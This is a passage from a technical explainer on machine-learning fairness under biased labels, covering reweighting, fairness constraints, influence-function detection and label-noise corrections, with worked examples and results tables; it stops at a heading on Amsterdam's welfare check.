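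Relabelling and preferential sampling generally gave the best combinations of accuracy and equality. Reweighting kept accuracy high but tended to leave a larger gap between groups. Decision trees and other classifiers that react strongly to small changes in the data narrowed the gap more than stable classifiers did, but they also lost more accuracy.

The researchers worked out what removing a gap must cost. If a classifier reproduces the records perfectly and the overall share of favourable predictions stays fixed, each point taken off the gap costs this many points of accuracy:

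2 × (group A's share of the data) × (group B's share of the data)

For the bank this comes to half a point, so removing the 40-point gap lowers accuracy by 20 points, which matches the 20 labels that massaging would change. Real classifiers can lose less accuracy because many of their predictions are close to 50-50, and changing one of those lowers expected accuracy only slightly.

All these accuracy figures depend on the recorded labels being correct. Kamiran and Calders considered that problem and kept the recorded labels, because any other yardstick would need an assumption about who had been mislabelled. The pay gap in Adult may well be unjust, but the labels still record what people earned. When massaging relabels a woman as a high earner, her new label is false, because she did not earn more than $50,000.

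Their main justification is legal and doesn't require the labels to be wrong. They cite a 2011 ruling in which the European Court of Justice barred insurers from charging women less than men, despite clear evidence that male drivers had more accidents. An insurer that follows this rule gives up some accuracy to comply. A bank that reweights its data because it thinks the labels are false, however, needs evidence that they are.

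In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) compared the Kamiran and Calders weights with equal weights on 11 datasets, including a well-known German file of 1,000 credit customers. They trained 1,000 random forests per method on each split of the data and scored each method on the range of trade-offs it offered between fairness and predictive performance. Overall, the Kamiran and Calders weights were not significantly better than equal weights.

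An evolutionary search, which repeatedly mixes and mutates the best sets of weights so far, found weights that did better, especially when the goal was demographic parity. The comparison somewhat favours the search, because its 1,000 models used many different sets of weights, while the models for each other method differed only in their random seeds. The search therefore produced a wider range of compromises.

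### When the recorded gap is real

In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested the same weights on simulated data in which every label was correct. For each run, they generated 10,000 people, trained classifiers on 7,000 and tested them on the other 3,000. They varied group A's size and true base rate across six conditions and repeated each 3,000 times.

In one condition, group A was a fifth of the population and had a base rate of 13.5%, against 10% in group B. Reweighting shrank the gap between the groups' false negative rates from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1 and changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points. But about three quarters of the reduction in the gap came from making the classifier worse for group A, whose false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%.

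The table shows the logistic regression results for the group with the higher base rate in each condition where the rates differed. Logistic regression is a standard formula that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability.

| Group with the higher base rate | Base rates | Rise in its false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (20% of people) | 13.5% and 10% | 6.1 points | 82 |
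| Half of people | 13.5% and 10% | 3.6 points | 48 |
| Half of people | 10% and 7% | 5.3 points | 53 |
| Majority (80% of people) | 10% and 7% | 2.0 points | 20 |

Small groups pay more because the weights pull every group towards the overall base rate, and the majority largely determines that rate. With a minority at 13.5% and a majority at 10%, the overall rate is 10.7%. For logistic regression with the group column included, the weights shift a group's log-odds by

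log-odds of the overall base rate − log-odds of the group's own base rate.

That is −0.26 for the minority and +0.08 for the majority. The minority's effective cut-off rises from 50% to about 57%, and the majority's falls to about 48%. If two people from different groups both have a true risk of 52%, the classifier now flags the one from the majority and misses the one from the minority, the group with more illness.

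Overall accuracy does not show this because the errors move from one group to the other. In a population of 10,000, these figures would mean about 16 more missed cases in the minority and about 17 fewer in the majority. The minority also has fewer false alarms, which offsets most of its loss of accuracy. For every 10,000 minority members, the group lost 154 flags, of which 82 were correct and 72 were false alarms.

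The pattern held for all six types of classifier in the study, and the minority's false negative rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points. With a decision tree, the two groups had almost equal false negative rates until reweighting created a gap of 4.3 points.

These results depend on the labels being correct, and Ionescu and colleagues stress that under-recording could reverse the conclusion. They give the example of postpartum depression, for which women from racial and ethnic minorities in the US are less likely to be screened or treated. Their recorded rate may therefore be too low even if their true rate is higher. Reweighting would then raise their predicted risk, which may partly correct the error.

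Reweighting might not correct much of the bias in the records. If a minority's true rate is 13.5% but doctors record only about half the cases, its recorded rate will be roughly 7%. With a majority at 10%, the overall recorded rate is 9.4%, and the weights raise the minority's rate only to that figure. The formula can equalise the two recorded rates, but it can't detect that the minority's true rate is higher than the majority's.

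In the simulations, the group column was also the only input that distinguished the groups, so the classifier could adjust each group's risk separately. Many clinics, however, refuse to use race as an input. The classifier would then pick up the group difference from correlated features, and the effect of the weights on each group would be harder to predict.

### A model of the biased labeller

Kamiran and Calders choose weights that make the training data look fair. Jiang and Nachum instead start with a model of how the labels went wrong. They imagine a labeller, such as a loan officer or an exam board, who tries to be accurate but is biased. The labeller knows each person's true chance of having the outcome, and uses the labelling closest to the truth among all those with a given amount of bias.

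"Closest" here means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. That choice gives the recorded labels an exact form:

recorded chance of label y ∝ true chance of label y × exp(−Σ λ<sub>k</sub> c<sub>k</sub>(x, y))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and x stands for the person's features. Each c<sub>k</sub> is a function that expresses a fairness criterion for one protected group, and its average is zero when the criterion holds. Each λ<sub>k</sub> measures how strong the bias is. For demographic parity, the formula means the labeller multiplied the odds of everyone in a group by the same constant. Weights with the opposite sign in the exponent cancel the bias.

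Nobody knows the λs in advance, so a program searches for them:

1. Set every λ to zero, give every case the same weight and train a classifier.
2. Compare the share of positive predictions in each protected group with the share overall.
3. Raise a group's λ if its share is too low, and lower it if its share is too high, in proportion to the difference.
4. Give the group's positive examples a weight of e<sup>λ</sup>/(1 + e<sup>λ</sup>) and its negative examples a weight of 1/(1 + e<sup>λ</sup>). For someone in several groups, add up the λs first.
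5. Train again with these weights and return to step 2.

Jiang and Nachum ran the loop for 100 rounds in their experiments. If a group's λ settles at 0.69, its positive examples weigh 2/3 and its negative examples 1/3, which doubles the group's odds of a positive label. Unlike the Kamiran and Calders formula, the loop checks the classifier's predictions and keeps adjusting the weights. In simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, weights calculated once from the counts only halved the difference in positive predictions.

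The theorem that training with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels holds for any loss function. The weights do change how much each kind of person counts, but with a flexible enough classifier that stops mattering as the data grow, and a further theorem bounds the typical error by a constant times

n<sup>−1/(4 + 2D)</sup>,

where n is the number of cases and D the number of features. This can be extremely slow. With ten features, halving the bound takes about 17 million times as much data. The rate improves if the data really vary in only a few dimensions, which is common. Both theorems take the right λs as given, and neither shows that the loop will find them.

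The guarantee is weaker still for equal opportunity and equalized odds. Those criteria depend on who truly has the outcome, and the program doesn't have that information. Jiang and Nachum substitute the recorded labels, so the program measures the bias in the data using the same suspect labels.

### What the weights cost on five datasets

The table gives their results for demographic parity. The gap is the difference between the share of positive predictions in a protected group and the share overall.

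| Dataset and task | Error, ordinary training | Error, reweighted | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing: who will subscribe to a product | 9.41% | 9.63% | 3.5 points | 0.6 points |
| German credit: who is a bad risk | 24.85% | 25.15% | 7.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Adult: who earns over $50,000 | 14.15% | 16.51% | 11.7 points | 0.4 points |
| COMPAS data: who will reoffend | 31.49% | 35.44% | 20.5 points | 1.6 points |
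| Communities: which have high crime | 11.62% | 30.06% | 42.1 points | 1.1 points |

The increase in error depends mostly on the size of the initial gap between the groups. On German credit, where the protected groups are people on either side of age 30, the increase is negligible. If the test set contained about a third of the 1,000 customers, it amounts to one extra mistake.

On the communities data, reweighting greatly reduces accuracy, and the classifier is wrong about 30% of the time. The task was to pick out the 30% of communities with the most crime, so the reweighted classifier is no more accurate than a program that never calls any community high-crime.

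Enforcing equal opportunity increased the error less. On Adult, the error rose only from 14.15% to 14.46%, while the gap in true positive rates fell from 12.0 points to 0.9. Across all the datasets and criteria, Jiang and Nachum's method left the smallest gap in 15 of 20 comparisons with ordinary training and two other approaches, one that sets a separate cut-off for each group after training and one that adds a penalty for unfairness during training.

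These tests can't show whether the method recovered the true labels, because the error rates are measured against the recorded ones. If the recorded labels are biased, some of the added errors are correct predictions counted as wrong.

To test their method against known labels, Jiang and Nachum took MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and changed a random 20% of the training labels to "2". They set a target of 10% for the share of 2s in the classifier's predictions, the same share as in the correct data.

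| Training | Accuracy on correct labels |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 97.85% |
| Corrupted labels, ordinary training | 88.18% |
| Corrupted labels, adjustment after training | 89.79% |
| Corrupted labels, penalty during training | 94.05% |
| Corrupted labels, Jiang and Nachum's weights | 96.16% |

The weights recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the corruption doesn't strictly fit the model of the labeller. The labeller in the model would never label an unmistakable 7 as a 2, but the random changes often gave such 7s the label 2. The program also had the correct rate of 2s, and a bank or clinic usually lacks that kind of information.

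Few real datasets come with both biased and unbiased labels. *ABCFair* (2024) used one about school performance and trained several fairness methods on the biased labels. As usual, accuracy fell as fairness increased when the predictions were scored against the biased labels, but it rose with fairness when they were scored against the unbiased ones. The methods that had looked best on the biased labels also did worse on the unbiased ones. A developer who picks a method by its accuracy on labels that may be biased may therefore pick the wrong one.

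### When the true labels do not meet the criterion

Jiang and Nachum's proof assumes that the true labels meet the chosen fairness criterion. If they don't, the program still produces a classifier that does, and its output doesn't show that the assumption was wrong. The program treats any real difference between the groups as bias and removes it.

The simulations by Ionescu and colleagues show roughly what happens under demographic parity when the true base rates differ, because both methods shift each group's odds. Jiang and Nachum's loop would shift them further.

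Equalized odds allows base rates to differ, but assuming that the true function satisfies it still implies equal base rates unless the features determine every outcome with certainty. The true function in Jiang and Nachum's model gives each person's actual chance of the outcome, so it is a calibrated score. To satisfy equalized odds, its average must be equal across groups among people with the outcome, and also among people without it. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a calibrated score can meet both conditions only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

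Equal opportunity is a weaker assumption. It requires only that people who have the outcome have the same average true risk in each group, which is possible even when base rates differ. But it can also fail, for instance if a disease is easier to recognise from the available features in men than in women.

Demographic parity doesn't determine the true base rates, even when they are equal. The clinic's recorded rates of 20% and 10% are consistent with more than one shared true rate, and the one the loop reaches depends on which groups the clinic declares protected. If the clinic names only group B, the loop raises group B's rate until it matches group A's 20%. If it names both, the loop lowers group A's rate and raises group B's until they meet somewhere in between.

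The other half of Jiang and Nachum's assumption is that the labeller's bias multiplies the odds of a label by a constant. This leaves certainties unchanged, so the labeller is never wrong about clear-cut cases. Doctors who overlook half of a group's patients, however obvious the illness is, violate this assumption. Suppose group B has 100 people who are certainly ill and 900 who each have an 11% risk of being ill, for a true base rate of 20%.

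| | True risk | Recorded risk, half the diagnoses missing | Risk after reweighting to a 20% average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clear cases | 100% | 50% | 74% |
| 900 others | 11% | 6% | 14% |

The average predicted risk is right, but the predictions are too low for the clear cases and too high for everyone else. With a cut-off of 50%, the clinic would still call in the right people. If it had only enough places for people with a predicted risk above 80%, it would call in nobody from the group.

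*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), a theoretical comparison of reweighting and fairness constraints, likewise found that reweighting works under some models of bias but not others.

### Looking for the wrong labels

These methods all either adjust whole groups or use scores already affected by the bias to guess which individuals to relabel. A developer who could find the individual wrong labels could correct them and leave the rest of the data alone. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tried to find such labels by asking which training cases were responsible for a classifier's mistakes.

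The direct way to find out would be to remove one training case, retrain, and see whether the classifier still makes a particular mistake. Repeating this for thousands of cases would take far too long. An influence function estimates the answer without retraining. For a training case j and a test case k, the score is

influence = −∇L(k)<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(j)

L is the loss on a case. The gradient ∇L describes how that loss changes with each of the classifier's parameters, and the Hessian matrix H describes how sharply the average training loss curves around their current values. The product is a score that estimates how much the loss on the test case would rise if the training case were given slightly more weight. A high positive score means that the training case pushed the classifier towards the mistake.

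The researchers first took MNIST images of 4s and 9s and relabelled a fifth of the training 9s as 4s. They trained a small neural network on the relabelled data, then scored each training image by its average influence on the test images that the network misclassified. At one threshold, the scores picked out almost 90% of the relabelled images and 0.4% of the others. Someone checking labels by hand would review about 1,100 images, of which about 40 would be false alarms.

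Chest X-rays were much harder. In the CheXpert collection, Jørgensen and colleagues took images labelled as showing pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and changed a fifth of those labels to negative. The altered cases again tended to have higher scores, but many correctly labelled images scored just as high. For one misclassified X-ray they examined closely, three of the ten most harmful training images had altered labels. They used only the network's last layer to calculate H because using the whole network was impractical, which may partly explain the difficulty.

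Most earlier work on influence functions and fairness used influence scores to choose weights for the training cases. *IFFair* (2025), for example, adds up each case's influence on the members of each group and reweights the cases to reduce the disparity. This method doesn't separate wrong labels from right ones, since a correctly labelled case can widen the gap between groups as easily as a mislabelled one.

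Detection can flag the wrong training cases when the test labels are also biased, which neither experiment tested. Jørgensen and colleagues corrupted only the training labels, so when the network disagreed with a test label, the network was usually wrong. A clinic's test and training labels come from the same doctors. If the classifier correctly identifies an undiagnosed patient in the test data as ill, the clinic will count that as an error, and the training cases with the highest influence scores will be the correctly diagnosed patients who resemble her.

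## A theorem on fairness constraints: when they recover the right classifier

With plenty of accurate data, a fairness constraint can't reduce a classifier's errors, because it only rules classifiers out. But on biased data, it may rule out the classifier that looks best because of the bias. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl prove that under certain assumptions, the equal opportunity constraint recovers exactly the classifier that would be best on the true data.

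### Two ways to enforce a constraint

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) adjust decisions after training. Suppose a bank scores every customer and wants to lend to good risks (people who would repay). To satisfy equal opportunity, it chooses the pair of cut-offs, one for each group, that makes the fewest errors while accepting the same share of each group's good risks. Equalized odds also requires the bank to accept the same share of each group's bad risks, and often no pair of cut-offs does both. The bank then has to decide some cases at random, for instance by accepting people between two cut-offs with a probability of 40%. Randomizing makes decisions less accurate for the group whose risk the score predicts better.

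Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, enforce the constraint during training. They turn the problem into a series of ordinary training problems with weighted data. For equal opportunity, it works roughly like this:

1. Train a classifier with equal weights and compare the groups' true positive rates on the training data.
2. Raise the weight of good risks in the group with the lower rate, and lower the weight of good risks in the other group.
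3. Train again, and keep adjusting the weights while a gap remains.
4. Keep the classifiers from all the rounds. For each new customer, pick one of them at random and use its decision.

As with Kamiran and Calders's weights, changing the weights moves each group's cut-off. If good risks have weight w and bad risks have weight 1, the program accepts people whose chance of being a good risk is above 1/(1 + w).

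### A group whose good risks are missing

The theorem by Blum and Stangl needs all of these assumptions:

- Only group B's data are biased, and group A's are accurate.
- The classifier can use group membership, or work it out from other features, so it can apply a different rule to each group.
- The best possible rule accepts the same share of each group.
- The best rule makes some mistakes, because the features don't fully determine who will repay. Its error rate, η, is below one half. It is the same in both groups, and the same among the people the rule accepts as among those it rejects.
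- Good risks in group B disappear from the data at one rate and bad risks at another. Some of the remaining good risks then get a "bad" label by mistake. None of this depends on any other feature.
- The data are so plentiful that chance plays no part.

Equal acceptance shares and equal error rates together imply that the groups have the same true base rate.

Suppose each group has 18 people and η is one third. In each group, the best rule accepts six good risks and three bad ones, and rejects three good risks and six bad ones. If two thirds of group B's good risks are missing from the data, the people in group B whom the best rule would accept include two good risks and three bad ones, and those it would reject include one good risk and six bad ones. Bad risks are now the majority in both sets, so training without a fairness constraint produces a classifier that rejects everyone in group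 B.

| Rule | Recorded errors, group A | Recorded errors, group B | Total | True positive rates, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule in both groups | 6 | 4 | 10 | 67% and 67% |
| Best rule in A, reject all of B | 6 | 3 | 9 | 67% and 0% |
| Reject everyone | 9 | 3 | 12 | 0% and 0% |
| Accept everyone | 9 | 9 | 18 | 100% and 100% |

Among the 18 real members of group B, the best rule makes six errors and rejecting everyone makes nine. In the recorded data, however, rejecting everyone in group B looks better, with nine errors against ten for the best rule.

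Equal opportunity rules this policy out, because a bank that rejects all of group B would have to reject all of group A as well, which raises the total to 12 errors. The best rule still satisfies the constraint. Good risks in group B are missing from the data at the same rate on both sides of the line, so the rule accepts two thirds of those that remain, just as it does in group A. It has the fewest recorded errors of all the rules that satisfy the constraint.

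The weighting procedure recovers the best rule by shifting weight between the groups. If good risks count double in group B and two thirds in group A, the two good risks in group B outweigh the three bad ones, 4 to 3. In group A, the six good risks among the people the best rule accepts still outweigh the three bad ones, also 4 to 3. The program requires no information about whether people are missing from the data, or how many.

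### The recovery conditions

Let r be group B's share of the population. Let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of its good and bad risks that stay in the data, and ν the share of the remaining good risks with a wrong label. Training with the equal opportunity constraint recovers the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

In words, when both groups' records are pooled, recorded good risks must outnumber recorded bad ones among the people the best rule accepts, and recorded bad risks must outnumber recorded good ones among the people it rejects. Group A's accurate records can make up for group B's biased ones if group A is large enough. In the example, it is large enough as long as group B is less than three quarters of the population.

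The proof compares the best rule with every other rule that satisfies the constraint. Some of these rules accept people they should reject and reject people they should accept within the same group. Correcting some of both mistakes can lower the recorded error without changing the true positive rate. The remaining rules lie on a straight line between the best rule and either accepting or rejecting everyone. Recorded error changes at a constant rate along such a line, so it is lowest at one end, and the two conditions ensure that this end is the best rule.

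If group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, the conditions hold for any amount of this kind of bias, even if nearly all of group B's good risks are missing or have the wrong label. That is a strong guarantee, but an error rate near one third is not unusual. In Jiang and Nachum's tests on the COMPAS data, ordinary training had an error rate of 31%. With η at that level, protection against any amount of bias requires group B to be less than about 27% of the population.

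### Which bias defeats which method

Blum and Stangl also examine equalized odds and a simple form of reweighting, which gives group B's good risks more weight until their weighted share of the group equals the share of good risks in group A.

| Method | People missing | Wrong labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers the best rule | Recovers the best rule | Recovers the best rule |
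| Equalized odds | Recovers the best rule | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Recovers the best rule | Recovers the best rule | Fails |

For the two constraints, success also depends on the recovery conditions.

Equalized odds fails when labels are wrong, because a good risk labeled "bad" counts as a false positive if the bank accepts that person. For example, if nobody is missing from group B but a third of its good risks have the wrong label, the nine people whom the best rule accepts include four recorded good risks and five recorded bad ones. The nine it rejects include two recorded good risks and seven recorded bad ones. The best rule still accepts four of the six recorded good risks, or 67%. But it also accepts five of the 12 recorded bad risks, so equalized odds excludes it because its false positive rate is 42% in group B and 33% in group A.

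Reweighting recovers the best rule in this example. Six of group B's 18 people have a "good" label, compared with nine in group A, so each of those six gets a weight of 2. Good labels then outweigh bad ones by 8 to 5 among the people whom the best rule accepts, and bad labels outweigh good ones by 7 to 4 among the rest. The implied risks are slightly off, but the yes-or-no decisions are still right because they depend only on which label has more weight.

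Reweighting can fail to correct a combination of biases. Suppose group B has 24 people, of whom six are good risks, and the features predict the outcome perfectly. Two thirds of the bad risks are missing from the data, leaving six, and three of the six good risks are wrongly labeled bad. The data now has 12 people from group B, three of them labeled good. That is 25%, the true share, so reweighting changes nothing. Yet of the six people the bank should accept, three are labeled good and three bad, and one more wrong label would lead the program to reject everyone in group B. Equal opportunity still works, because the best rule accepts every recorded good risk in both groups.

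### More than two levels of risk

In this model everyone in a group has one of only two levels of risk. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extended the theorem by working out what the bias does to each person's risk. If someone in group B has a true chance t of being a good risk, the recorded chance is

(1 − ν)t / [t + c(1 − t)], where c = β₋/β₊.

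With two thirds of the good risks missing, c is 3, so a true chance of 67% appears as 40% and a true chance of 33% as 14%. The ranking within the group doesn't change, so training with the constraint amounts to choosing a cut-off on the true chance in each group, even though nobody can see the true chances.

This also explains why the constraint doesn't have to correct the bias exactly. In the example, everyone's true chance is either 33% or 67%, so any cut-off in between gives the best rule. The weights of 2 and two thirds correspond to a cut-off of 60% in both groups, which gives the same decisions as the ideal cut-off of 50%.

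Sharma and Deshpande show that when the error rate is uniform, the recovery conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. The same conditions suffice if the error rate varies from person to person, up to a ceiling below one half, provided the best rule satisfies equal opportunity on the true data.

Real data seldom have a gap in true chances around 50%, but letting the classifier abstain can create one. If it refers everyone with a true chance between 30% and 70% to a loan officer, the theorem can cover the people outside that range. A wider range tolerates more bias but gives the loan officer more cases to decide.

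A more general version covers any family of classifiers and any data, as long as small changes in people's risks would leave the same classifier best, but it allows much less bias. If the best classifier stays best under changes of 5%, good and bad risks in group B must stay in the data at rates within 5% of each other. The example, which keeps a third of the good risks and all of the bad ones, is far outside that limit.

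### Whom to count for demographic parity

Blum and Stangl conclude that demographic parity fails under every kind of bias in their model, while Sharma and Deshpande give exact conditions under which it succeeds. They disagree because they count different people when comparing acceptance shares.

In the example with missing good risks, 12 of group B's 18 people remain on file, and the best rule accepts five of them, or 42%. It accepts 50% of group A, so it fails demographic parity when acceptance rates are calculated on the file, as Blum and Stangl do. A classifier trained with the constraint then has to accept some people in group B whom it should reject, or reject some in group A whom it should accept.

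Sharma and Deshpande's proof treats acceptance shares as unaffected by the bias, which amounts to counting all 18 people, including the six missing ones. When everyone is counted, the best rule accepts half of each group and so satisfies demographic parity. It also makes fewer recorded errors than accepting or rejecting everyone, so training would recover it. Their result therefore applies to a bank that can compare acceptance shares in the whole population, not just among the people on file.

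Wrong labels, by contrast, remove nobody from the file. Favier and colleagues prove that label bias leaves the distribution of the features unchanged, so the share of each group that a rule accepts on the file is the true share. Blum and Stangl's verdict is too harsh in this case. If a third of group B's good risks are wrongly labelled, the best rule accepts nine of 18 people in each group and makes 13 recorded errors, compared with 15 for rejecting everyone and 21 for accepting everyone. A demographic parity constraint would recover the best rule, whereas equalized odds would exclude it.

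Favier and colleagues also prove a more general result. If good risks are under-represented in one group's data and the other group's data are accurate, even the true, perfectly fair model accepts different shares of the two groups in the recorded data, unless the features carry no information about the outcome in the affected group. Forcing the shares to be equal therefore overcorrects.

Earlier experiments had already run into this problem. Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness*, compared methods on data for which they knew both the true and the biased labels. Some of the data were entirely simulated. For the rest, they treated the rearrest labels in the COMPAS data as the truth, removed records until the groups had equal base rates, and then corrupted the labels. They used demographic parity in two ways. Both added a penalty to the training error:

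penalty = (average predicted chance in group B − average predicted chance in group A)²

One version calculated the averages on the training data and the other on a separate set of people without labels. They also tested Kamiran and Calders's weights.

When only the labels were biased, the fairness methods often looked less accurate than ordinary training if scored against those labels. They were more accurate if scored against the true labels, and their advantage grew with the amount of bias. *ABCFair* found the same reversal in real school records that had both kinds of labels.

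The researchers then kept label bias at 20% and removed positive cases of the protected group from the training data. The weights and the training-data penalty now overcorrected, selecting members of the protected group more often than others. As more cases were removed, the disparity grew and accuracy fell. The penalty computed on people without labels kept selection rates almost equal throughout, because those people were a representative sample of the population. A bank could do something similar with a list of all its applicants, if that list is representative.

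In one test, Wick and colleagues left the COMPAS base rates unequal. The fairness methods then lowered accuracy when there was little label bias and raised it only when the bias was large enough.

### When the true base rates differ

Every version of the recovery theorem for equal opportunity requires the best rule to satisfy that criterion on the true data. The best rule may fail to do so if base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Suppose η is again one third, but the best rule accepts half of group A and a quarter of group B. If each group has 36 people and all the records are accurate, the numbers are as follows.

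| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People whom the best rule accepts | 18, of whom 12 are good risks | 9, of whom 6 are good risks |
| People whom it rejects | 18, of whom 6 are good risks | 27, of whom 9 are good risks |
| True base rate | 50% | 42% |
| True positive rate | 12/18 = 67% | 6/15 = 40% |

The constraint excludes the best rule even though nothing is wrong with the data. As in the dispute over COMPAS, the rule's error rates differ because the groups have different mixes of risk. Here, base rates that differ by eight percentage points lead to true positive rates that differ by 27 points.

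The way to satisfy the constraint with the fewest errors is to turn away about seven of the 18 people in group A whom the best rule accepts. Most of the seven are good risks, so total errors rise from 24 to about 26. If group A were twice as large, accepting 12 more people in group B, eight of them bad risks, would add fewer errors. Which group the extra errors fall on depends on the groups' sizes, much as it did when Ionescu and colleagues tested reweighting on correct labels in 2026.

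Equal base rates aren't enough for the constraint to recover the best rule if the bias depends on the features. In the first example, suppose the data omit four of the six good risks in group B whom the best rule accepts, but none of the three whom it rejects. The best rule then accepts two of the five recorded good risks, or 40%, and the constraint excludes it. This could happen if promising applicants from group B tended to borrow elsewhere. In a clinic whose doctors miss mild cases more often than severe ones, the opposite could happen, and the best rule would appear to have a higher true positive rate than it really has.

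### Nine methods on damaged data

The theorem assumes unlimited data and does not cover the software that developers use. Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, tested nine fairness methods on an artificial dataset and four real ones (Adult, COMPAS, German credit and bank marketing). They damaged the training data in the ways Blum and Stangl describe and left the test data unchanged. They kept 10% to 100% of the disadvantaged group's positive cases and 10% to 100% of its negative cases, testing all 100 combinations. Separately, they mislabeled 0% to 90% of its positive cases. They repeated everything five times.

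Many of the methods became much less accurate and less fair as the bias grew. Ordinary logistic regression, with no fairness method, changed relatively little and was often fairer than methods designed for fairness.

Kamiran and Calders's weights, Jiang and Nachum's loop, and the weighting procedure of Agarwal and colleagues all stayed stable in both error and fairness. A simpler version of the last procedure tries a range of weights and keeps a single classifier instead of choosing among several at random. It was very unstable, and the researchers suggest that randomness may help when data are biased. Adjusting cut-offs after training to meet equalized odds kept the fairness gap stable when people were missing from the data, except on the German credit dataset.

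The tests used the original recorded labels, so stable results are not necessarily correct. Base rates also differ between groups in datasets such as Adult, so the theorem's assumptions do not hold there, and the theorem cannot explain why the weighting procedure did well. Sharma and colleagues leave that question open.

They do prove a bound for Kamiran and Calders's weights when positive or negative cases are missing. With enough data, the error on the true population is at most about

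(16/α³) × the error of the best classifier,

where α is the size of the smallest combination of group and label divided by the size of the largest. The bound holds no matter how many cases are missing, as long as some remain, although more missing cases mean that the program needs more data. But it's very loose. Even if all four combinations are equally common, so that α is 1, the factor is 16, and the bound is informative only if the best classifier is wrong less than about 6% of the time. If one combination is half as common as another, the factor is 128.

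### Labels wrong in both directions

In Blum and Stangl's model, the only labelling errors are good risks labelled "bad". Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, show that requiring equal opportunity can do serious harm when errors go both ways and affect the groups unevenly. In one of their examples, each person has one of four combinations of features ("profiles"). Group A's labels are correct, but a quarter of group B's are wrong.

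| Profile | Group A, truth | Group A, recorded as positive | Group B, truth | Group B, recorded as positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 negative | 0 | 300 negative | 75 |
| 2 | 100 negative | 0 | 100 positive | 75 |
| 3 | 100 positive | 100 | 100 positive | 75 |
| 4 | 100 positive | 100 | 100 positive | 75 |

The true base rate is 50% in both groups. An ordinary classifier that doesn't use group membership accepts profiles 3 and 4. It classifies everyone in group A correctly but misses 100 of the 300 positive cases in group B. According to the records, though, its true positive rate is 100% in group A and 50% in group B.

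With an equal opportunity constraint, the classifier with the fewest recorded errors accepts profiles 2 and 4, which gives a recorded true positive rate of 50% in both groups. It is now wrong about 200 of the 400 people in group A and still misses 100 positive cases in group B. The constraint helps nobody, and the classifier isn't fair either, since its actual true positive rate is 50% in group A and 67% in group B.

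A formula from Sharma and Deshpande explains why this bias does so much more damage than the kind Blum and Stangl studied:

recorded true positive rate = s × true positive rate + (1 − s) × false positive rate

Here s is the share of recorded positives that are really positive, and the rates on the right are the real ones. If errors only turn positives into negatives, every recorded positive is real, so s is 1 and the recorded rate is correct. In the example, 75 of group B's 300 recorded positives are false, so s is 75%, and the ordinary classifier's real rate of 67% appears as 50%.

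Wang and colleagues found similar harm in the Adult data. They changed 30% of women's labels, in both directions, and left men's labels unchanged. Enforcing equal true positive rates lowered accuracy from 92% to 88% for women and from 80% to 73% for men. The false positive rate for men rose from 47% to 84%.

Their remedy is to correct both the training error and the constraint, using the rate at which labels are wrong in each group. Let ε₊ be the share of a group's positive cases with a negative label, and ε₋ the share of its negative cases with a positive label. The corrected loss for a recorded positive is

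[(1 − ε₋) × loss if truly positive − ε₊ × loss if truly negative] / (1 − ε₊ − ε₋),

and the formula for a recorded negative swaps the roles of the two labels. On average, this equals the loss the program would have calculated from the true labels. In group B, where both rates are 25%, rejecting a recorded positive costs 1.5 errors and rejecting a recorded negative costs −0.5. Rejecting profile 2 therefore costs 75 × 1.5 − 25 × 0.5 = 100 errors, which is exactly the number of positive cases it misses.

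The corrected constraint is less well justified. Wang and colleagues estimate the real true positive rate as (1 − ε₊) times the recorded true positive rate plus ε₊ times the recorded false positive rate. Their proof assumes that the classifier's decision is independent of the true label given the recorded label, which isn't generally true. For the ordinary classifier in their example, the formula gives a true positive rate of 42% for group B, further from the real 67% than the uncorrected 50%. Sharma and Deshpande's formula, solved together with the matching one for the false positive rate, gives 67%.

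Even so, the method often helped in experiments, perhaps because much of the improvement comes from the corrected loss. Wang and colleagues heavily corrupted the training labels, enforced equalized odds with the procedure of Agarwal and colleagues, and tested the resulting classifiers on unaltered labels. The table shows the largest gap between groups in true or false positive rates, followed by accuracy.

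| Training | Adult | COMPAS data, four groups | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.5 points, 83.8% | 5.9 points, 66.0% | 0.7 points, 74.5% |
| Corrupted labels, no correction | 8.4 points, 76.1% | 12.9 points, 53.7% | 2.7 points, 70.5% |
| Corrected, true noise rates | 1.5 points, 81.2% | 0.9 points, 65.7% | 11.8 points, 68.5% |
| Corrected, estimated noise rates | 1.4 points, 76.0% | 2.5 points, 58.8% | 11.1 points, 71.5% |

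On German credit, which has only 1,000 records, the correction made the gap about four times as large. On the other two datasets it greatly reduced the gap, but most of the accuracy gain disappeared when the program had to estimate the noise rates. It estimated them by training a preliminary classifier on the corrupted labels and looking for labels that this classifier confidently contradicted. A bank could get more reliable estimates by checking a random sample of its records in each group against the truth, where that is possible.

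The correction can also damage labels that don't need it. When Wang and colleagues ran it on the Adult dataset without corrupting the data, the estimated noise rates lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 77.0% and widened the gap from 0.5 points to 3.5.

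## Amsterdam's welfare check: reweighting tried in practice

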